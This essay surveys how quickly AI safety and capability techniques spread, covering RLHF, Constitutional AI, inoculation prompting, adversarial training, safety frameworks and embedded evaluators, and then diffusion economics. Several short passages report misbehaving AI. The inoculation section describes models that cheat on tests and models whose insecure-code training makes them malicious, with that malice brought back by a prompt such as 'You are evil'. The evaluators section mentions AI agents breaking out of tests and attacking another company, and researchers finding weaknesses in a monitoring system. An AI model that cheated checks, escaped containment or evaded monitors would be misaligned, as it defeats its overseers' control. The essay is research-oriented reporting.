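RLHF began as a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer could reward the robot for some simple measure of success, but it would often find a way to score well without doing what its owner wanted. The paper linked this problem to a wider worry about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, so safety was part of the motive from the start.

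Their method replaces the formula with people's choices. The system tries things out, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment a score. The system then trains by trial and error to earn high scores. If the scores in two clips add up to R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

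P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The main requirement is human time, and the 2017 experiments showed that a small amount could be enough. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and they judged less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach as a 2012 paper, which had applied it to much simpler problems. Counting from that paper would add five years to the lags below.

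A 2018 extension let people demonstrate a task as well as compare clips, but three of its authors had worked on the original paper, so it wasn't independent work. By September 2019 outside researchers were analysing the method, in the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). Independent study therefore began no more than 27 months after the original paper.

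Moving RLHF from simulated robots to text took longer than its inventors expected. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled trying it in mid-2017, with a colleague's help, on a language model with an older design than the Transformer. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a version for text in the first half of 2018, an estimate he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving had to build much of the software for training language models this way while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2.

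The team published its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's writing. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* followed in September 2020 with much better results. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Christiano thought this version looked ready for products.

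In January 2022 InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions, became the default for OpenAI's paying developers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) describes the three training steps. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, the first model was trained to give answers that scored well. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022.

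It is unclear which of these releases first used RLHF. Commenters under Christiano's post pointed out that, according to OpenAI's index of its models, text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating outputs that people rated highly. Only text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, had trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The lag from the 2017 paper is 4.6 years if any training on human ratings counts as RLHF, and 5.5 years if reinforcement learning is required.

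### Did RLHF spread because it was safer or because it sold?

Christiano worked on RLHF because he wanted to try more ambitious safety methods that also depend on expensive human judgments, and most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought such training impractical. Whether companies adopted it for the same reason is disputed, and the argument began in the comments on his own post, two months after ChatGPT came out.

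He had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. This baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. He also argued that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially largely because they said controversial things, so he saw the safety and commercial benefits as much the same.

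Christiano replied that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than its predecessor. He credited ChatGPT's success to a convenient conversational product, easy access and a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought someone else would probably have used RLHF, since the ChatGPT team's leader already specialised in reinforcement learning.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies, and Habryka took it as a sign that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not a viable product. But it was an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and another commenter pointed to Character.AI, which had impressed people with a chatbot apparently built from prompts and imitation. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is a cleaner test of RLHF's effect, though commenters noted that OpenAI may also have changed the training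 data.

The dates favour a commercial explanation for the later spread of RLHF. The 2017 paper and the 2020 results were public, but most of the industry adopted RLHF only after ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Meta released a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT. This suggests that evidence of safety alone had not been enough to persuade most developers. It doesn't prove that RLHF made ChatGPT popular, because a company copying a successful product will copy all of its methods.

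### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* in December 2022. The method replaces many of the human judgments in RLHF with the model's own. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices. Anthropic used human comparisons to teach helpfulness but not harmlessness.

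The developer therefore pays for more computation and less human labour, and contractors have to read fewer disturbing outputs. A company that already has an RLHF system can keep most of it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three months after the method was published, and explained that May that it had trained Claude this way. In September 2023, Google researchers published a test of the second stage on summaries. People preferred models trained with either AI or human feedback to a model trained with neither, by about the same margin.

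It is harder to say when another developer adopted the method, because the nearest equivalents differ substantially. OpenAI trained o3, a 2025 reasoning model, with a technique it calls deliberative alignment, so that the model can reason about the company's written safety policies before it answers. Both methods train a model on written rules, but counting deliberative alignment as adoption of Constitutional AI would stretch the term, much as dating convolutional networks from the Neocognitron does.

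### Inoculation prompting

Two teams published inoculation prompting within days of each other in October 2025. A model trained on flawed data, such as computer programs that pass their tests by cheating, might learn to cheat elsewhere too. To reduce this, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the cheating, then leave it out when people use the model. The model learns to cheat when told to, and picks up less of a general habit of cheating.

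*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to Misbehave at Train-Time Improves Test-Time Alignment* (Wichers et al., 2025) reports a small test of the technique in which training favoured playful, brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of the brevity but almost all of the playfulness it would have learned otherwise.

Inoculation prompting requires a developer to add only a sentence or two to each prompt, plus some work to find the right wording, so it spread quickly. On 21 November 2025, less than two months after the papers on it appeared, Anthropic said that it had been using the method to train Claude. Anthropic researchers had co-written one of the papers, so the company may well have started using it before publication.

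Quick adoption left little time to learn the method's limits. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training Can Suppress Them at Test-Time* (2025), the other October paper, describes models trained on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Inoculated models behaved well by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the malice back. Prompts that only mentioned writing secure or insecure code also had some effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the method works best if the instruction can make the model misbehave before training, but models often refused. The researchers had to try ten rewordings of one prompt to find a version that worked better.

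### Adversarial training against small input changes

In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed training networks on such pictures, with the correct labels attached. This is adversarial training. (People also use the term for training a chatbot on hostile prompts, which is a different method.) Its standard form comes from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues:

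minimise over w the average of [ maximum over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ].

w stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the size of the error. The change to the picture, δ, must stay within a small limit. The inner part searches for the change that increases the error most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

A developer who used a seven-step search would need roughly eight times as much computation for training, because each step of the search takes about as much as an ordinary training step. The resulting network was also less accurate on ordinary pictures. On a standard set of small pictures, Madry and colleagues' network got 87.3% right, compared with 95.2% for the same design with normal training. Under a strong attack, it got only 45.8% right.

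Even so, academic interest in adversarial training was immediate. A Japanese team published a variant in July 2015, about six months after the method appeared, and a large literature followed. Companies were slower to use it in products. In 2020 Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems and found that most lacked the tools to defend themselves. One documented use in released models came from Google, which published image-recognition networks trained with a modified version in November 2019, nearly five years after the original paper. Google's researchers used adversarial training because they had found a way to make it *increase* accuracy on ordinary pictures.

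The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, may create the demand that customers did not. It will require high-risk systems to have appropriate protection against attacks of this kind. It doesn't require adversarial training, so a company could comply by other means.

### Company safety frameworks

Some safety ideas are promises rather than training methods. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to having certain safeguards in place if tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It pledged to pause if those safeguards were not in place. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes such policies as conditional red lines. Painter works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

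OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and by the end of 2025 METR counted 12 that had. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law took effect in January 2026, 27 months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic was using its policy well before then, and tested Claude 3 under it before releasing the model in March 2024.

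This is fast for regulation, partly because publishing a framework costs a company little while its models are far from the danger thresholds. The larger expense comes later, when a model gets close and the company has to build the safeguards or wait.

Around that time, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, which had lasted 29 months. The change came in version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A count of companies with frameworks would not show this change, because Anthropic still had one. California's law also allows such revisions, provided that the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

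The new version relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on AI systems that automate AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It is easier to verify that a company has published a report than that it has kept a promise to pause, but someone still has to check the report's reasoning.

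### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly had limited access to AI companies' work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. METR's staff examined GPT-4 before its March 2023 release but did not test the final version.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and attacked another company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Negotiations were difficult, and according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic disputed that this applied to all its discussions.

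Ten days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model designs. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can object to a redaction publicly. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

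OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

| Assessor | Subject | Length or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during training | One large training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
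| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to interview staff. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to add people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He is right that the assessors have much less access than employees do.

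Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers should at least learn what it could not examine. Outsiders with limited access have already found real problems. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

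Independence is harder to secure when the company chooses its own evaluator. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that an open letter from a group of evaluators argues against combining such work with other significant business. Six large AI companies also promised at the White House in September to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the steps are voluntary. As of late November 2026, two companies have begun using embedded evaluation, and no law requires it.

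### The lags compared

The table gives each lag in years from the stated starting point. The two policy ideas count as in use once a company has begun to apply them.

| Idea | Start | Studied by others | Used | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | 2.3 at most | 4.6 or 5.5 | No |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 0.7 | 0.2 | No |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | 0 | 0.1 at most | No |
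| Adversarial training | December 2014 | 0.5 | 4.9 for accuracy; unclear for security | 9.5, as a goal in law |
| Company frameworks | September 2023 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 by policy; 2.3 by law |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | – | 0.1 | No |

These figures don't suggest that safety ideas generally spread more slowly than capability techniques. The median lag to use for the four training methods is 2.4 years, close to the 2.3 years calculated from Barnett's catalogue. The match is partly luck, because the median is sensitive to the dates and methods chosen. It rises to almost three years with the stricter date for RLHF and adversarial training counted as still unused for security after nearly twelve years. It would be under a year if the sample included one more method like inoculation prompting.

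The spread within the group is more informative than its median. Constitutional AI and inoculation prompting changed one part of an existing training process, and neither made the product noticeably worse. RLHF needed capable language models and new software before it could work on text. Adversarial training had neither problem by 2019, but it took a lot of compute and usually reduced accuracy.

In all four cases, the first documented user was a company whose own researchers had helped develop the method. The short lags therefore show how quickly a developer can use its own staff's work, but are weak evidence of how quickly an idea from a university would reach the same model. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the online magazine Transformer, describes a small field whose researchers share offices, friends and funders and often publish on forums instead of waiting for peer review.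 This probably gets ideas into companies faster, but it also means fewer outsiders have tested them first.

Six cases are very few, and choosing well-known ones introduces survivorship bias. The table has no row for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, or for iterated amplification, in which a person uses AI helpers to judge harder work. Christiano hoped that RLHF would lead to both.

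The dates of use also come mostly from the companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it began using inoculation prompting, or how much of Claude's training involved it. A developer has an incentive to advertise a safety method it barely uses and to keep quiet about a technique that gives it a commercial advantage. If that happens often, safety ideas will seem to reach practice faster than they do, and capability techniques will seem to take longer.

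## How implementation complexity and economic value affect the speed of adoption

Inoculation prompting was easy to add to existing training and came into use within two months, while RLHF needed much more preparation and took over four years. Both cases fit the common claim that simple and profitable ideas spread fastest. The argument for the claim runs like this:

1. People who might adopt a technique weigh what they expect to gain against what it will cost them.
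2. A complex technique costs more, because it demands more work, skill, computing power or changes to existing systems. The adopter also has less reason to be confident that it will work.
3. If two techniques offer the same gain, the simpler one will spread first. If they are equally simple, the more valuable one will.

Whether a simple technique with a small gain spreads faster than a difficult one with a large gain depends on how strongly implementation complexity and economic value each affect adoption. Economists first measured these effects on farms and in heavy industry.

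### Hybrid corn and industrial machinery

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, compared how quickly farmers in different parts of the United States switched to hybrid seed. He fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and for smaller districts, then recorded when each curve began to climb, how steeply it climbed, and where it levelled off. Griliches (1960) reported an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, and found the same pattern for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

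The profits of both seed companies and farmers helped explain all three numbers. A hybrid that did well in one area could do badly in another, so breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the best return. Once the seed was on sale, the farmers' gain from switching helped determine how steep the curve was and how high it went. A region could therefore adopt late because its farmers had no suitable seed to buy, rather than because they were slow to see the advantage.

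Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied twelve innovations in brewing, coal mining, steelmaking and railroads. The process was slow. On average it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation, according to Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. Mansfield found that the steepness k of the logistic curve closely followed the equation

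k = a + 0.530p − 0.027s.

Here p is the innovation's profitability. Mansfield calculated it by dividing the payback period that firms required of an investment by the payback period the innovation actually offered. The payback period is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. The size of the investment, s, is the initial outlay as a percentage of a firm's total assets. The constant a varies by industry, from −0.29 in brewing to −0.52 in steel and −0.59 in railroads.

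Suppose two techniques become available to steel companies that each have $100 million in assets and require an investment to pay for itself in four years:

| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Saving per year | $0.2 million | $2.5 million |
| Payback period | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Profitability, p | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Size of investment, s | 0.5 | 5 |
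| Growth rate, k | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Years from 10% to 90% use | 14.0 | 10.8 |

For technique B, k is −0.52 + 0.530 × 2 − 0.027 × 5, or 0.405, and dividing 4.39 by that gives 10.8 years. B costs ten times as much as A but spreads faster because it pays for itself sooner. If B saved only $2 million a year, its payback period would be the same as A's, and its spread would take almost 23 years because of the larger outlay. On these figures, a difficult technique can spread faster than an easy one, but only if its return is clearly better.

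Mansfield's equation fits his data with a correlation of 0.997, but such a close fit is less impressive when six adjustable numbers (four industry constants and two coefficients) are fitted to only twelve innovations. The estimated effect of investment size is a little under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that profitability matters is much stronger. All twelve innovations succeeded, so the equation describes only how fast successful innovations spread.

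Adoption speed also depends on the industry. In *Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, Mansfield calculated that, even with the same profitability and relative cost, an innovation would take fourteen years longer to go from 10% to 90% use on the railroads than in brewing. He suggested that conservative managers, poor finances and the attitude of railway workers might be responsible.

Metcalfe points out the further difficulty that an innovation's profitability changes as it spreads. Suppliers improve it and cut its price, and the makers of the older technology often improve their product in response. A technique that spreads quickly may become cheap and easy to use because so many people have adopted it.

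### Rogers's five attributes

Many factors besides profit and investment affect how easily people adopt a technique. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who first published *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962, described innovations by five attributes. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's needs and existing practice, and complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily people can test it on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

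Tornatzky and Klein (1982) reviewed 75 articles on how the attributes of innovations relate to their adoption. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationships with adoption, and the relationship was negative for complexity. These relationships were not necessarily large, and later findings about organisations often conflict. The timing of surveys can also mislead. People who have used a technique for a year will probably rate it as less complex than they would have before adopting it, so researchers who survey them only then could mistake familiarity for a cause of adoption when it was a result.

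### Most changes to the Transformer did not help

Researchers may ignore a technique because they judge its gain too small to justify the effort, or because it offers no gain. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They implemented a wide range of these changes in one codebase, trained each version with the same settings as a plain Transformer of 223 million parameters, and compared the results on text prediction, three language tasks and English-to-German translation.

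Most changes made no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants in the main results, about 15 ended with a lower loss than the plain Transformer's 1.838, where loss measures error in predicting unseen text. That count overstates the number of distinct, meaningful improvements, because five of the 15 were versions of a single idea, the gated linear unit, and two others beat the plain model by less than 0.01.

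The variants that clearly helped were mostly of three kinds. Some were small changes, such as a different activation function, the simple formula a network applies to the output of its units. Others added parameters or slowed the model down. A third group had been developed in the same software that Narang and colleagues used for the tests, which suggests that details of the software affect whether a technique works.

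SwiGLU and ELU both replace the standard activation function and are about equally easy to implement, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of value on adoption. SwiGLU is the best version of the gated linear unit, in which the network computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them together, so that one set controls how much of the other passes through. It lowered the loss to 1.789 without reducing speed, while ELU raised the loss to 1.932. SwiGLU, the more valuable technique, is now a standard part of language models, and ELU is not.

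To check their implementations for mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct. To test whether different settings would help, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. Only two improved on its first result, and none matched the plain Transformer.

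They also took the low rate of adoption as a sign that most changes don't work reliably outside their original setting. This is reasonable, but because their conclusion rests partly on adoption rates, it is not fully independent evidence that adoption follows value.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes, using models with 1.2 billion parameters and comparing average scores on 12 benchmarks. They ran the unmodified model three times to see how much scores varied by chance. Allowing for that variation, six changes raised the average score, six lowered it and seven made no clear difference.

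Testing 19 improvements can produce apparent successes by chance, so Zhao and colleagues multiplied each p-value by 19 to correct for this. Two improvements remained statistically significant. Training with one of them, HybridNorm, then broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. That result is also uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of normal variation. A more cautious test, comparing three runs with Softpick and three without, gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that becomes 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

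Both teams kept their settings fixed, whereas a developer who wanted a technique to work would adjust them. AttnRes, a method from Moonshot's Kimi team, reduced performance by six percentage points in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used one variant of it and did not tune it. Moonshot's engineers presumably got better results from it. A technique that works only after careful tuning has some value but is harder to adopt, so a failure in these tests could reflect either low value or the difficulty of tuning.

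### Small gains and large ones

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer could reach the same performance with about 1/22,000 of the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each technique contributed to that gain by changing the components of small models one at a time.

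Most individual components made training less than twice as efficient, and many had much smaller effects. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects gave a predicted improvement of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9 times. A technique's value therefore depends on which others the adopter already uses, and a developer with an up-to-date system has less to gain from adding another.

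In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the main exception was the Transformer, which was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at modest performance and 29 times as efficient at higher performance. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer had raised efficiency 352-fold. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data, and only a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they included combined.

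Epoch AI finds the argument about scale plausible but objects to extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of computation, from the original experiments to leading models. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training, which may account for much of the progress. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily. Gundlach and colleagues accept that more careful tuning might narrow the gap for the LSTM. The evidence for small gains from individual components is stronger because the team measured them directly, though only in models of up to 29 million parameters.

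A small gain in efficiency can be worth a lot of money on a large training run. A technique that makes training 1.2 times as efficient saves about $17 million on a $100 million run but only $17 on a $100 experiment, though the engineering work may be much the same. A large company can therefore have good reason to adopt a difficult technique that a university group sensibly ignores. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that efficiency is an incomplete measure of value. Some changes mainly make training more stable, and avoiding a failed run may save more than making a successful one slightly cheaper.

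### The cost of checking a technique that pays off at scale

Suppose that a new technique's efficiency relative to the old method is

f(C) = (C / 10²⁰)^0.075

where C is the number of calculations in a training run. The technique breaks even at 10²⁰ calculations. The cost column assumes that a run of 10¹⁸ calculations costs $2 and that the price per calculation stays the same.

| Calculations | Relative efficiency | Cost of one run |
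|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.71 | $2 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | $200 |
| 10²² | 1.41 | $20,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.00 | $2 million |

A researcher who tests the technique for $2 will find that it wastes computing power and will probably drop it, even though a test at 10²⁴ calculations would show that it halves the cost. A fair comparison needs several runs with the technique and several without, to rule out luck, so the cost of testing at the largest scale quickly exceeds $10 million.

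Researchers can save money by running several small tests and looking for a trend. In this example, efficiency improves from 0.50 at 10¹⁶ calculations to 0.71 at 10¹⁸, which suggests that the technique will eventually pull ahead. But this assumes the trend will continue, which is the assumption Epoch AI questions in the work of Gundlach and colleagues.

Training at larger scale can also expose problems. HybridNorm's failure did not show up in Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models, each of which took eight processors about 16 hours to train. It showed up in larger models, each of which took two groups of processors about three days, or about nine times as much processor time if each group had eight. Techniques that need such large tests have poor trialability, in Rogers's terms. They may have to wait until a company is willing to risk a large run, as did multi-query attention,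 whose benefits were hard to see in small models.

### FlashAttention: hard to write, easy to use

A technique that is complex for its inventor can be simple for everyone else to use. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in May 2022, is an example. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so 8,000 tokens produce a table of 64 million scores for each head. A graphics processor has a small, fast memory on the chip and a larger, slower one beside it. Ordinary attention writes the whole table to the slower memory and reads it back, so it spends much of its time moving data.

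FlashAttention avoids storing the table. For each token, the result of attention is a weighted average, N/D, with

N = Σ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ and D = Σ exp(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score for token i and vᵢ is its value. Both are sums, so the program can work through the text in blocks small enough for the fast memory, add each block's contribution to running totals, and discard the scores. At the end it divides one total by the other. (It also rescales the totals along the way, because the exponentials could otherwise grow too large for the computer to handle.) The answer is the same as before apart from rounding.

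Implementing FlashAttention well takes detailed knowledge of how a processor moves data, which few AI researchers have. They didn't need it, because others added the method to software libraries. Meta's first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, used an attention program from the xFormers library that drew partly on FlashAttention. In March 2023, ten months after the FlashAttention paper, PyTorch 2.0 included the method in its standard attention function. Researchers could then use it by calling one function, and some probably did so without knowing.

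The library writers adapted techniques for researchers, much as breeders and seed companies had adapted seed for farmers. Most people can't use a technique until someone adapts it to local conditions, so even a very profitable one may spread slowly before then. Once a good version exists, its complexity mainly affects the people who maintain it.

Packaging very likely helped FlashAttention spread quickly, but FlashAttention also offered a large gain in speed with no change in the model's answers, and would have attracted users even if it had been awkward to install. Some important adoption can also come before packaging, because library maintainers have limited time and tend to add what people are asking for. PyTorch, for example, added Muon after Moonshot had shown that it worked in a very large model.

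### Mixture-of-experts: valuable, but demanding for the user

In tests by Narang and colleagues, mixture-of-experts layers reduced the loss from 1.838 to 1.785 while adding only about 5% to the number of operations. A simplified version called the Switch Transformer reached 1.758. Drawing on other research, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that mixture-of-experts layers make training about twice as efficient, a larger gain than they found for most of the components they tested.

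A mixture-of-experts model is hard to run because every expert has to be in memory, even though each token needs only a few. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need at least nine processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, the number DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, would fit on one. The processors also have to send tokens to one another constantly, and uneven routing leaves some processors idle.

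Software can take over part of this work but can't remove the need for memory. A company that answers thousands of requests at once can keep all the experts in use, while a researcher who runs one request at a time needs the same memory and leaves most of it unused. This may partly explain why almost eight years passed between Google's 2017 paper and DeepSeek-V3, although Google and others built mixture-of-experts models in the meantime.

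Adversarial training has the opposite problem to FlashAttention. One line of mathematics describes it, but a developer may need eight times the computation to use it. The four techniques compare as follows:

| Technique | Difficulty for the inventor | Difficulty for the user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Low | Low | Standard in language models |
| FlashAttention | High | Low, once packaged | In PyTorch within ten months |
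| Adversarial training | Low | High | Few known uses in products |
| Mixture-of-experts | High | High | Common in very large models, after several years |

How hard a technique is to use matches the outcomes better than how hard it was to invent. But this comparison covers only four well-known cases, and the difficulty ratings are rough judgments made with the outcomes already known. Barnett's catalogue gives the idea little support, since techniques that leave a model's answers unchanged reached leading models no sooner than other techniques did.

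### Other explanations

Papers by famous researchers and large companies get more attention, and their techniques may also be better or more clearly explained. But fame doesn't fully explain how quickly a technique is adopted. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, was the lead author of Google's 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts and proposed SwiGLU in 2020, yet SwiGLU became standard sooner.

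Published code makes a technique easier to try. But inventors who are more confident in their results may be more likely to publish their code, so a link between public code and fast adoption could partly reflect quality. Inefficient software can also make a technique seem to need more computation than it does. In tests by Narang and colleagues, product key memory, which looks up stored information as it processes each token, reduced the loss to 1.798 but trained at one-fourteenth of the normal speed. They attributed its extremely high operation count to an inefficient implementation. How well a technique fits the hardware has a similar effect. For example, Moonshot's many small experts suited Muon's calculations.

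The adopter's skills also matter. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) used publications from 1980 to 2020 to compare scientists outside AI who had begun to use it with similar scientists who had not. Scientists who had previously worked with computer scientists or experienced users of AI were more likely to adopt it. Access to powerful computers mattered in only a few fields, including chemistry and medicine. About half of those who tried AI kept using it. Continued use was less likely when the first project had too many computer scientists, perhaps because the other scientists never learned to do the work themselves.

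These are correlations, and a biologist who already wants to use AI may look for a computer scientist to work with. The study also treats AI as one broad technology and doesn't compare simple techniques with complex ones. Bianchini and colleagues cite a survey by the journal *Nature* in which 80% of scientists who had tried AI named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using it more. Most of those with no experience said they did not find it useful for their research. People who have yet to adopt a technique may be unsure of its value, and discover its complexity only after they start.

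None of these studies isolates complexity or economic value as a cause of adoption speed within AI research. Griliches and Mansfield linked profit to adoption speed, but they studied seed and machinery. Tornatzky and Klein reviewed innovations in general. Narang, Zhao, Gundlach and their colleagues measured whether techniques worked and how much they saved, but not who adopted them or why.

Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they choose 40 published techniques that no major library includes, write easy-to-use versions of 20 picked at random, and count the users of all 40 a year later. Random selection should make the two sets similar in fame and quality, so the difference in use would show the effect of the complexity that users face. Value is harder to vary, since nobody can assign a technique a larger gain. Researchers could come close by charging randomly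 chosen research groups different prices for computing power, because a technique that saves computation is worth more to a group that pays more for it.

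## How long AI's dominant paradigms have lasted

Paradigms generally outlast the individual techniques used within them. Researchers have variously concluded that AI's main approach changes every few years, about once a decade, or about every twenty years. The common claim that a research community's ruling theory lasts between two and ten years is best treated as a hypothesis, because none of the histories of AI discussed below proposes that range.

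AI got its name in 1956, seventy years ago. If its paradigms had followed one another without gaps and lasted two to ten years on average, there would have been 7 to 35 of them.

### From hand-written rules to models that reason

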